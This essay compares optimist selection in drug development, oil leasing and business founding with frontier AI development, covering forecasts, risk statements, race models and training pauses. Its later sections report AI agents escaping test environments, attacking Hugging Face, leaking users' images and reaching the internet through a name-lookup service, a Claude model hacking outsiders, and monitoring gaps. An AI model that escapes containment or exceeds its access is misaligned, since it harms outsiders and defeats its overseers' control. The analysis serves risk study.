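A drug that works can still sell less than expected. Fierce Pharma describes a 2013 study in which Cha, Rifai and Sarraf, of the consultancy McKinsey, compared 1,700 sales forecasts for 260 drugs with the drugs' actual peak sales. More than 60% of the forecasts were at least 40% too high or too low. Even six years after launch, forecasts were still off by 45% on average.

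These forecasts came from financial analysts, not the companies, and were not generally too optimistic. The median forecast was within 4% of actual peak sales. Before launch, analysts tended to overestimate sales of drugs from small companies and underestimate sales of those from large ones. The study covered only drugs that reached the market, not drugs that companies abandoned because their expected sales were too low.

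When forecast errors are large, the drugs that look most promising tend to disappoint even if overestimates and underestimates roughly balance, because the highest forecasts are more likely to be too high. EP Vantage's *Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013) describes this pattern among expected best-sellers, where the drugs with the highest forecasts often disappointed and some low forecasts proved far too low. According to L.E.K. Consulting, 40% of new products fell more than 20% short of the forecasts made just before launch.

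### Firms that depend on one drug

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) compared mature drug companies with young firms that had not yet developed a successful drug. They studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The young firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

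The young firms seem to have set a lower standard for continuing past Phase I. Weaker drugs alone would not explain why they stopped fewer candidates at that point, because firms applying the same standard to worse candidates should have stopped more.

Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' incentives. Suppose a firm has one drug and $50 million in cash. The next trial would use all of the cash and has a 5% chance of making the firm worth $400 million. The trial is worth only $20 million to the shareholders, so they would do better to take the cash back. But the managers would lose their jobs if the firm closed, so they have a reason to run the trial even if they agree that the chance is only 5%. A manager at a large company can drop the same drug and move on to the next one.

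The pattern was stronger among young firms with large cash reserves. This fits the explanation from incentives, because managers with plenty of cash don't have to persuade new investors. But it would also fit honest optimism, because a manager who believed the chance of success was 20% would also run the trial and need money to do it. The result suggests that having to raise money restrains young firms, whatever their managers believe. To separate belief from self-interest, researchers would need the managers' private forecasts, or records of whether they bought or sold their own firm's shares.

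Other data support the claim that young firms are less selective. Danzon and colleagues studied more than 900 firms and estimated that a drug had a 94% chance of passing Phase I if its firm had experience with one earlier Phase I drug, and a 90% chance if the firm had experience with 15. But in Phases II and III, drugs from more experienced firms did better. The researchers suggest that experienced firms may apply stricter standards early on.

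Arora and colleagues used more than 3,000 projects that began between 1980 and 1994 to estimate firms' standards for taking a drug forward separately from their ability to develop it. After allowing for differences in selection, established companies were better at developing drugs than new biotechnology firms. So young firms' later failures do not all come from continuing with drugs they should have dropped.

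Roland reports that small companies' programmes that used AI had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above that of similar programmes without it. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, where they should have done worse if the companies had simply let more weak drugs through. The higher Phase I pass rate therefore need not mean a lower standard, though the number of programmes was small.

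### Drugs bought from other firms

Small firms often license their drugs, selling the right to develop them to companies with more money. When several companies compete for the same drug, the winner may be the one that most overestimated its value, a problem known as the winner's curse. Sellers may also keep their best drugs and offer the rest. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. Either problem could make licensed drugs fail more often than drugs a company develops itself.

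The studies disagree:

- In 1997, Gary Pisano found that licensed drugs did worse, in a study of 260 biotechnology projects. Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman (2017), in *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?*, object that Pisano treated one drug tested for several diseases as several drugs.
- Danzon and colleagues found that drugs developed in an alliance between firms were 9 percentage points more likely to pass Phase II and 14 points more likely to pass Phase III. In Phase I, alliances made almost no difference.
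- Arora and colleagues found no difference between drugs that firms licensed out before human trials and drugs that the same firms kept.
- Neuberger and colleagues found almost no difference either. Drugs licensed in Phase I reached the market 23% of the time, compared with 21% for drugs that firms developed themselves. For Phase II, the figures were 29% and 30%.

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Danzon and colleagues counted any alliance formed before the trial phase ended. Arora and colleagues point out that large companies often sign marketing deals for drugs that are already doing well, so success may have led to the alliance. A buyer's experience and money may also improve a drug's chances, which would hide a poor choice of drug.

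The comparison by Neuberger and colleagues is the fairest, because it matches drugs by the stage at which the buyer acquired them. It covers 196 licensed drugs and 634 that firms developed themselves, all from biotechnology companies. The researchers attribute the result to the care that buyers take, which may include repeating important experiments in another laboratory, reading the original notebooks and having doctors go through individual patients' records. They also note that a seller that has run out of money may part with an excellent drug.

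Success rates can test for a lemons problem, but they are a weak test of the winner's curse, because a buyer can choose drugs that succeed as often as anyone else's and still pay too much for them. In 2008, the Danish company Lundbeck paid $100 million for the European rights to Flurizan, an Alzheimer's drug already in Phase III, and the drug failed six weeks later. In 1995, Genentech agreed to invest less than $60 million in a deal for a cancer drug, now called Rituxan, which had worldwide sales of about $5 billion in 2008. Two cases cannot show whether buyers overpay on average, and none of these studies compares prices with returns across many deals, as economists did for oil leases.

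The contracts limit how much a company loses when it overestimates a drug. Lundbeck had agreed to pay up to $250 million more if regulators approved Flurizan, and it never owed that money because the drug was never approved. Oil companies lack this protection because they pay their whole bid before they drill.

### Making it easier to stop

Large companies have other drugs to turn to, but they can also find it hard to stop a project. Arora and colleagues note that a drug backed by a high-status research team may enter trials even if it falls below the company's usual standard. Danzon and colleagues suggest that a large company's researchers may judge their own compounds less objectively than investors judge those of a small firm.

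AstraZeneca changed its rules for advancing drug candidates in 2011, after several years of doing worse than the industry average. It began judging projects on whether they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. It also encouraged teams to find out whether a drug worked, not just get it to the next stage. Morgan and colleagues (2018), writing from inside the company, reported that the share of candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* cites AstraZeneca and Pfizer as evidence that focus and firm oversight can triple success rates.

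AstraZeneca's improvement is large, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. A company that changes its rules after an unusually bad period is likely to do better afterwards, whatever the new rules are. IQVIA, which sells services to drug companies, also picked its examples from the successes.

A company can raise its success rate in Phase III and still end up with fewer good drugs. In the earlier example, 16 good drugs and 16 useless ones passed Phase II. Suppose the company raises its standard, so that only 10 of the 20 good drugs and 4 of the 80 useless ones pass. The success rate in Phase III rises from 50% to 71%, but the company has dropped six more drugs that work. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the company saves by running fewer trials.

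### What the approval authority stops

Before human trials, the FDA decides whether a company may test its drug on people, but it does not assess whether the drug is a good investment. An over-optimistic company can therefore enter human trials as long as its trial meets the FDA's requirements. After Phase III, the company has to show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Companies themselves stop most of the drugs that never reach the market. At Norstella's rates, about 93 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I drop out before their makers apply for approval, and regulators approve 92% of the seven or so that remain. But companies decide which drugs to stop knowing that they cannot sell one without good evidence. If they could sell a drug after Phase I, a firm with only one drug and little cash would have a strong incentive to do so.

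The rule also changes who is harmed by optimism. When a drug fails in trials, investors lose their money and some volunteers and patients will have taken risks for a treatment that did not work, but millions of other patients never take it.

An approval requirement stops the most optimistic company from deciding for everyone whether a drug is sold. Suppose 20 companies each have a useless drug that they believe works. If each company could sell its drug on its own judgement, all 20 drugs would reach patients. By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a significantly favourable result in a single trial. If the authority requires one such result, the chance that at least one of the 20 drugs is approved is about 40%. If it requires such a result in each of two independent trials, the chance is about 1%. These figures don't depend on how confident the companies are, provided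 that they report every trial and cannot keep repeating trials until one succeeds.

The protection is weaker against harms that trials are too small or too short to reveal. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody will experience it in a trial where 3,000 people take the drug. Doctors may then discover it only after the drug is on sale, when the authority can still restrict or withdraw the drug.

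## What is known about the beliefs of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers can be too optimistic in two ways. They may expect their models to become more capable and profitable than they turn out to be, or they may underestimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Similarly, a drug company can overestimate how well its drug works or underestimate the side effects. Selection could favour either kind of optimism, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

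Optimism about capability can raise people's estimates of risk, because AI has to be very capable to cause a global catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance that anyone will build such AI within twenty years, and a 50% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is 5%. A founder who puts those chances at 90% and 10% has an overall estimate of 9%, even though he is more optimistic than she is about both capability and safety. So a founder who talks about a high risk may still be unusually hopeful that he can build AI safely.

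### Forecasts of capability and revenue

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what company leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

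The table gives some of the forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
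| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

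Individual predictions by company leaders look worse. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. By August 2026 the website had settled five forecasts and found only one correct. Among the other misses, Elon Musk of xAI had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

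These two verdicts on company leaders are compatible, because a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss in the Ledger but as a small error for Todd. The Ledger also tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and people are more likely to notice extreme predictions. But all three of the leaders' misses were in the direction we would expect from optimist selection.

The most optimistic group came closest to the truth, although the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Outsiders seem to have shared an error that made their forecasts too low. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he gave weight to the slower trend before 2024. In the earlier bell-curve example, the highest of four estimates was too high by 1.03 standard deviations on average. If all four people also underestimate by one standard deviation for the same reason, the highest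 is too high by only 0.03. If they all overestimate by that amount instead, the highest is too high by 2.03. Oil companies shared an error in that direction in 1980, when they expected prices to keep rising.

### Judging leaders after their companies succeeded

Company leaders have advantages as forecasters. They see new models before the public does, and they decide how much computing power to buy, so their forecasts partly describe their own plans. But they are also a selected group, because the way AI has developed so far helped determine who leads these companies.

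Suppose ten companies each plan for a different speed of progress, from 1 to 10, and the actual speed turns out to be 8. The companies that planned for 7, 8 or 9 do well, while those that planned for slower progress fall behind and the one that planned for 10 runs out of money. A researcher who later scores the forecasts of the surviving companies' leaders will find an average error of 0.7, compared with 3.1 across all ten companies. The survivors would look like skilled forecasters even if each company had picked its number at random.

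Insiders' predictions have been much worse in other periods. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The Ledger's remaining miss is the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. AI advanced unusually fast during Todd's 18 months. Company leaders were not wildly too optimistic about that period, but this is weak evidence that they forecast well in general.

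Some people outside the companies expected even faster progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI surpassing humans at almost everything within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. So people can be at least as optimistic as company leaders about AI's future capabilities and far more worried about the consequences.

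### What Anthropic's staff expect

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of these staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

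*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the 1,334 staff came from every department and the 10,980 adults came from an online panel weighted to match the population. The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. Staff had no "don't know" option but could skip questions. When the polling company repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

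Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Staff report much larger gains from using it. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

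Experience is a plausible explanation, but selection would produce the same gap. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to apply to an AI company, and the company may prefer to hire them. The survey took place after staff had joined, so it has the same weakness as surveys that ask founders about their chances once they are in business. Comparing new and long-serving employees would help distinguish the two explanations. People in their first week should already be as optimistic as their colleagues if selection explains the gap, but have expectations closer to those of similar people elsewhere if experience does.

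The general public is also a poor comparison group, because few of its members could have worked at Anthropic. Published AI researchers are a better one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later date does not necessarily conflict with the answers from Anthropic's staff, because this milestone is much harder than a single discovery and the researchers answered almost three years earlier.

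### What company heads have said about catastrophe

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some company heads have also given probabilities:

- In October 2023, Amodei told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be 10–25%. This included people misusing AI and countries fighting over it.
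- In March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and said that the probable benefits outweighed this.
- In July 2025, Hassabis declined to give a number, but he called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible.
- In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been more dismissive. In July 2017, years before Meta released its first large language models, he called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible".

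Outside researchers do not seem to be more worried than Amodei and Musk. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a median chance of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least 10%. If the estimates were comparable, Amodei and Musk would be in the more worried half of the field. But Amodei was describing a broader set of disasters than the survey, and both men probably expect very capable AI sooner than most researchers do. As with the founder and the sceptic, they could give higher overall figures and still be more hopeful about how safely people can build it.

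A company head's public statements may also serve the company's interests. Talk of extinction can make a product sound powerful and help recruit people who care about safety. A company about to sell shares has reasons to play down the danger. These statements are therefore more like a promoter's published cost estimate than a forecast given in confidence to a researcher.

Some founders did express such fears before they had an AI company to promote. In October 2014, Musk called AI probably "our biggest existential threat". In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both helped found OpenAI that December. Several of its senior staff, including Amodei, later left and founded Anthropic, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as built around the fear that AI could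 end humanity. These cases count against the simplest version of optimist selection, in which people start AI companies because they see little danger. People can also start them because they fear what others would build.

But founders who fear AI in general may be confident in themselves. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". The company hopes to raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, and he argues that this works much better if it is at the frontier. The strategy depends on Anthropic's presence making the outcome safer than it would otherwise be. The estimate that matters here is therefore of the company's own influence, and it could be too high even if Amodei is right about the overall danger. Business owners in the 1985 survey made a similar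 distinction when they gave their own firm better odds than others like it. The probabilities listed above are for AI as a whole, so they do not measure how much safer each leader thinks his own company makes the world.

The average of the leaders' estimates may not matter much either, if the unilateralist's curse applies. Four worried developers would offer little protection if a fifth could cause the same harm and saw no danger. Zuckerberg's remark is old and includes no number, but it illustrates that company heads do not all hold the same view.

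### Do insiders judge the danger lower than outsiders?

METR, an outside organisation that assesses the dangers of AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about the risks of its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

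A separate threat in Anthropic's reports is misalignment in high-stakes settings. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

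Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had left out of the public version.

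In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared far more internal information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic and METR agreed about the level of risk in the August ratings but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. If Anthropic made an error here, it resembles overprecision more than overestimation. However, METR is only one outsider, and other critics might have judged the risk to be higher. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

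These ratings also cover a different period from the company heads' probabilities. Amodei can believe, without contradiction, that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk and that there is a 25% chance of AI going very badly in the end. A developer deciding whether to release its current model would rely on the rating of that model, while the longer-term estimate matters more for deciding whether to start or join the company.

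Company statements about particular incidents have sometimes been too favourable. Mowshowitz describes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration had led its model Claude to hack outsiders, and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter may reflect incentives more than belief, since a company writing to legislators has a reason to sound reassuring.

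In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter warning that the risks of AI included human extinction. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raised concerns.

The thirteen signers are a tiny share of the companies' staff, and most had already left. The letter still counts against the idea that working at a frontier developer requires believing that the danger is small. Employees know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, so the signers may have joined as optimists and become worried because of what they learned on the job. Some employees who become worried leave, as Kokotajlo did, which would make the remaining staff look less worried than everyone the company has hired.

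### What has been observed and what is assumed

Optimist selection begins with differing estimates, which have been observed for both kinds of optimism. Anthropic's staff, superforecasters and academic researchers expect very different speeds of progress. Some researchers give catastrophe almost no chance, while others put the chance above one in ten.

There is much less evidence for the second link, that a favourable estimate leads to entry. The link is likely for estimates of AI capability. A person who expects AI to stagnate has little reason to spend billions of dollars on it, and both company leaders and Anthropic's staff expect more progress than most people do. But none of the surveys described here recorded what employees believed before they joined, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from selection and how much from experience.

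The second link is an assumption when it comes to catastrophe. Anthropic's survey covered capabilities, adoption and jobs. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction but did not set out to compare company staff with people who had turned such work down. The best evidence on beliefs before entry is a few public remarks in which founders express more fear than confidence. These remarks cannot rule out selection among the thousands of people who later joined the companies, or selection on the narrower belief that one's own company can build AI safely.

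A direct test would resemble the British household survey that measured people's optimism before they became self-employed. Researchers could ask doctoral students in machine learning how soon they expect very capable AI, how likely it would then be to cause a catastrophe, and how much difference a careful developer could make. Several years later, they could compare the students who had joined frontier developers with those who had declined offers. If optimist selection applies to beliefs about safety, those who joined should have initially given lower chances of catastrophe than those who declined, even when both groups expected AI to advance equally fast.

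## Whether the findings transfer to frontier AI

Until someone runs such a test, the best guide is how closely frontier AI resembles the industries where researchers have studied selection. The table compares them on six conditions that affect how much harm optimist selection can do.

| Condition | Oil leases | Business founders | Infrastructure | Drug development | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
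| How far estimates differ, and how independent they are | Widely; shared surveys, separate interpretations | Widely; mostly separate | Widely; mostly a separate forecast for each project | Widely; partly shared science | Very widely; much shared evidence |
| Whether a higher estimate leads to entry | Yes, the highest bid wins | Partly | Yes, through approval | Yes, within each company | Probably for capability, unknown for safety |
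| Whether losses teach | Yes, after years | A little | Hardly, over 70 years | Yes, after each trial | Yes for small failures, no for a global catastrophe |
| Who bears the loss | Shareholders | Founders and lenders | Taxpayers | Investors and some trial participants | Investors if products fail, everyone in a catastrophe |
| Whether an outside body can refuse | Rarely does | Lenders can withhold money | Yes, but governments rarely cancel | Yes, the regulator | No general legal power in the US |
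| Whether one actor suffices for harm | Only to itself | Mostly to itself | To one country's taxpayers | Not while approval is required | Possibly to everyone |

### The closest industry on each condition

Oil leasing is the closest match to frontier AI in how widely estimates vary and how independent they are. Oil companies interpret the same seismic surveys separately, and AI developers read much of the same research. The highest bid for a tract was sometimes a hundred times the lowest, and estimates of extinction risk vary even more. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, mentions survey questions on which the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, though these were not surveys of developers.

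AI developers also use similar methods, so if one company's model is unsafe, its rivals' models are more likely to be unsafe too (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*). A mistake about those methods could mislead every developer at once, as a shared mistake misled oil companies in 1980.

In how optimism affects entry, AI developers most resemble business founders, for whom it is one motive among several. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the field in 2014 because he had become convinced that AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. He soon began to worry about the risks and asked himself whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risks depend on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. By this account, he entered because he had a high estimate of AI's capability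 and stayed partly because he was optimistic that the danger could be controlled. But he wrote this account twelve years after he entered, and founders' memories of their earlier expectations are unreliable.

Learning from small failures in AI resembles learning in drug development, since a developer can test a model and see within days what went wrong. No industry has an equivalent to a global catastrophe. The nearest comparison is a founder who stakes everything on a first business, but other founders can learn from her failure.

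Infrastructure most resembles frontier AI in who bears the loss, because promoters and AI developers both take risks with what belongs to other people. Some of OpenAI's mistakes have already harmed outsiders. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents the company was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Unlike a railway promoter, an AI developer would share the worst outcome with everyone else, which gives it some reason to be careful.

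Founders are again the closest match on whether outsiders can block a venture. Investors can withhold money from a restaurant or an AI company, but no American law gives anyone a general power to stop either on the grounds that its owners are too optimistic. On the last condition, the closest match is a drug company that needs no regulator's approval, but that company could harm only the people who took its drug, while the harm from frontier AI might not be limited to its users.

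### Where frontier AI is worse placed

Oil companies could learn to bid less because they eventually found out, by drilling, what their leases were worth. A global AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Smaller incidents help, but they may reveal little about rare failures, just as drug trials can miss rare side effects.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes an earlier decision of this kind. Some physicists working on the first atomic bomb feared it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued.

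Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the figure was only as reliable as the physicists' model of the explosion. An early hydrogen bomb test later released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one ingredient would react. They could correct their model after that test, but they could not have done so after a mistake about the atmosphere.

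The harm would also fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision. Choi and colleagues assume in their model that a developer pays for only part of the damage an unsafe system does. Such a developer may go ahead even when it correctly estimates that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. Overoptimism then adds to a risk that is already too high.

Finally, the least worried developer can determine how much risk everyone faces. When Texaco bid too much for oil leases, its own shareholders bore the loss, and Shell's accurate estimates protected it. If one AI developer is as mistaken about safety as Texaco was about oil, the other developers' accurate estimates may not protect them or anyone else. Optimist selection could therefore do great harm even if developers judge the danger correctly on average.

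### Where selection may be weaker

Few companies can build frontier AI, and the highest of a few estimates is less extreme than the highest of many. With five unbiased estimates and normally distributed errors, the highest is too high by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations. But the five developers may already have been selected from a much larger group. If their founders were the five most hopeful of a hundred people who could have started such a company, the five estimates are too high by an average of about two standard deviations. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how strong the selection was unless we also know how many others considered starting such a company and declined.

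Developers also know more about one another than bidders in a sealed-bid auction do. OpenAI published a technical report on its September containment failure within a week. Amodei writes that Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk and has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees. An overconfident developer could learn from this evidence without suffering a failure itself.

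Sharing evidence does not always make people's estimates converge. titotal describes a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in which participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signers evidently did not think everything would be fine if companies simply carried on. They could still believe that their own employer was safer than its rivals, as business owners often do.

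People who see the danger clearly may also build AI because they expect others to build it anyway. This would produce a crowded and hazardous race even if optimists were no more likely than others to enter.

### A race between developers who agree about the danger

Polborn's model shows how such a race could work:

1. Each developer decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more powerful.
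2. Beyond some level of freedom, the AI causes a catastrophe. Nobody knows where that level is, but all the developers agree on the probabilities.
3. The developer that allows the most freedom determines the risk for everyone. In a catastrophe, each developer loses 1.
4. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a prize worth π to it, and the others get nothing. More freedom gives a better chance of winning.

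The number α measures how much an advantage matters. If one of two developers allows 10% more freedom than the other, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30.

A developer that is more cautious than its rival can allow as much freedom as the rival does without adding to the risk, because the rival's choice has already set the risk. Matching the rival improves its chance of winning, so it does. In equilibrium, all the developers therefore allow the same amount of freedom, even if some want to win much more than others. The developer that values winning most determines that amount, because it has the most to gain from allowing more.

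With two developers, and a risk that rises in proportion to freedom, the lowest risk at which neither wants to go further is

απ/(απ + 4 + 2π),

where π is the value of winning to the keener developer. Suppose π is 0.1, so that it would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophic risk only in return for ten extra points of winning. The risk is then about 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30. A lone developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway. The two rivals would both prefer an agreement to take no risk, because each would still have an even chance of the prize.

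More rivals make the outcome slightly safer in this model, because each developer gains less from a small advantage when there are many. With five developers, the lowest stable risk is about 5% when α is 3 and 38% when α is 30. Polborn's general formula gives 32% when α is 30, but it rules out gains only from small increases in freedom, and a developer would gain from a larger increase.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that restraint has no downside except a lower chance of winning, and that developers know how much their rivals want to win. It also always has a second, worse equilibrium in which everyone allows the maximum freedom, because no developer can reduce the risk by holding back alone.

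### How racing and optimist selection differ

Racing and optimist selection both lead to too much risk, but they predict different beliefs among developers. Under selection, we would expect people who build AI to have started with lower estimates of the danger than similar people who declined to. In Polborn's model of a race, everyone has the same estimate.

Overconfidence and racing also differ in what better information would achieve. A developer that has underestimated the danger may stop when it sees convincing evidence. Developers in a race already know the danger and continue because stopping alone would let a rival win, so they need a limit that binds all of them.

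The effect of adding competitors also differs between the two models. In the unilateralist's curse, the chance that someone goes ahead with a harmful project keeps rising with the number of actors, while in Polborn's model nearly all the damage comes from adding the second developer.

Amodei's position partly fits both explanations. A developer trapped in a race should want rules that slow everyone down, and Amodei has called for legislation that would do so. But he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, which is a reason to race. He also expects great benefits and believes that people can build AI safely. That last belief is the kind of favourable estimate that selection would produce, though it may be correct.

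Developers' behavior will rarely show whether optimism or ambition drives them. In Polborn's model, a developer that thinks a catastrophe half as likely as its rivals do behaves almost exactly like one that values winning twice as much. The "most reckless" developer could therefore be the most ambitious or the most optimistic. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because an optimist who allows more freedom raises the level of risk, and more worried rivals then have no reason to stay below that level.

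Competition causes haste in some conditions but not others. Choi and colleagues model two companies that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately first. Release shows whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. If this advantage is strong enough, both may release too early, and sometimes each does so only because it expects the other to.

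If private tests are poor and two companies' systems are alike, each company may prefer to let the other release first and learn from the result. When the danger is high enough, neither releases early. This restraint depends on a company being able to see the danger and withdraw the product in time, so it would offer little protection against an irreversible catastrophe.

### Pauses as corrections

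The third link in the argument for optimist selection is that those who go ahead do not correct for having been selected. To correct fully, a developer would have to reason, before anything went wrong, that its own estimate of the danger is probably too low because people with higher estimates chose not to build AI. Pauses in training are some evidence of whether companies do anything similar.

OpenAI has paused twice. After discovering in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from their test environment and were attacking Hugging Face, it stopped training for two weeks and improved its controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

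On September 20, another agent reached the internet while working on an information-search task, although it was not supposed to have access. It could still connect to a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its controls and again stopped running its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

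OpenAI accepted a loss by pausing, so it was not simply ignoring bad news. But both times it was responding to a failure that had already happened, and its first set of improvements was too weak. Experienced bidders in laboratory auctions similarly learned to bid less without understanding why they should. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that it learns from incidents, but not that it adjusts its estimates of dangers it has not yet seen.

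Anthropic's delay comes closer to a correction in advance. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November announcement that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

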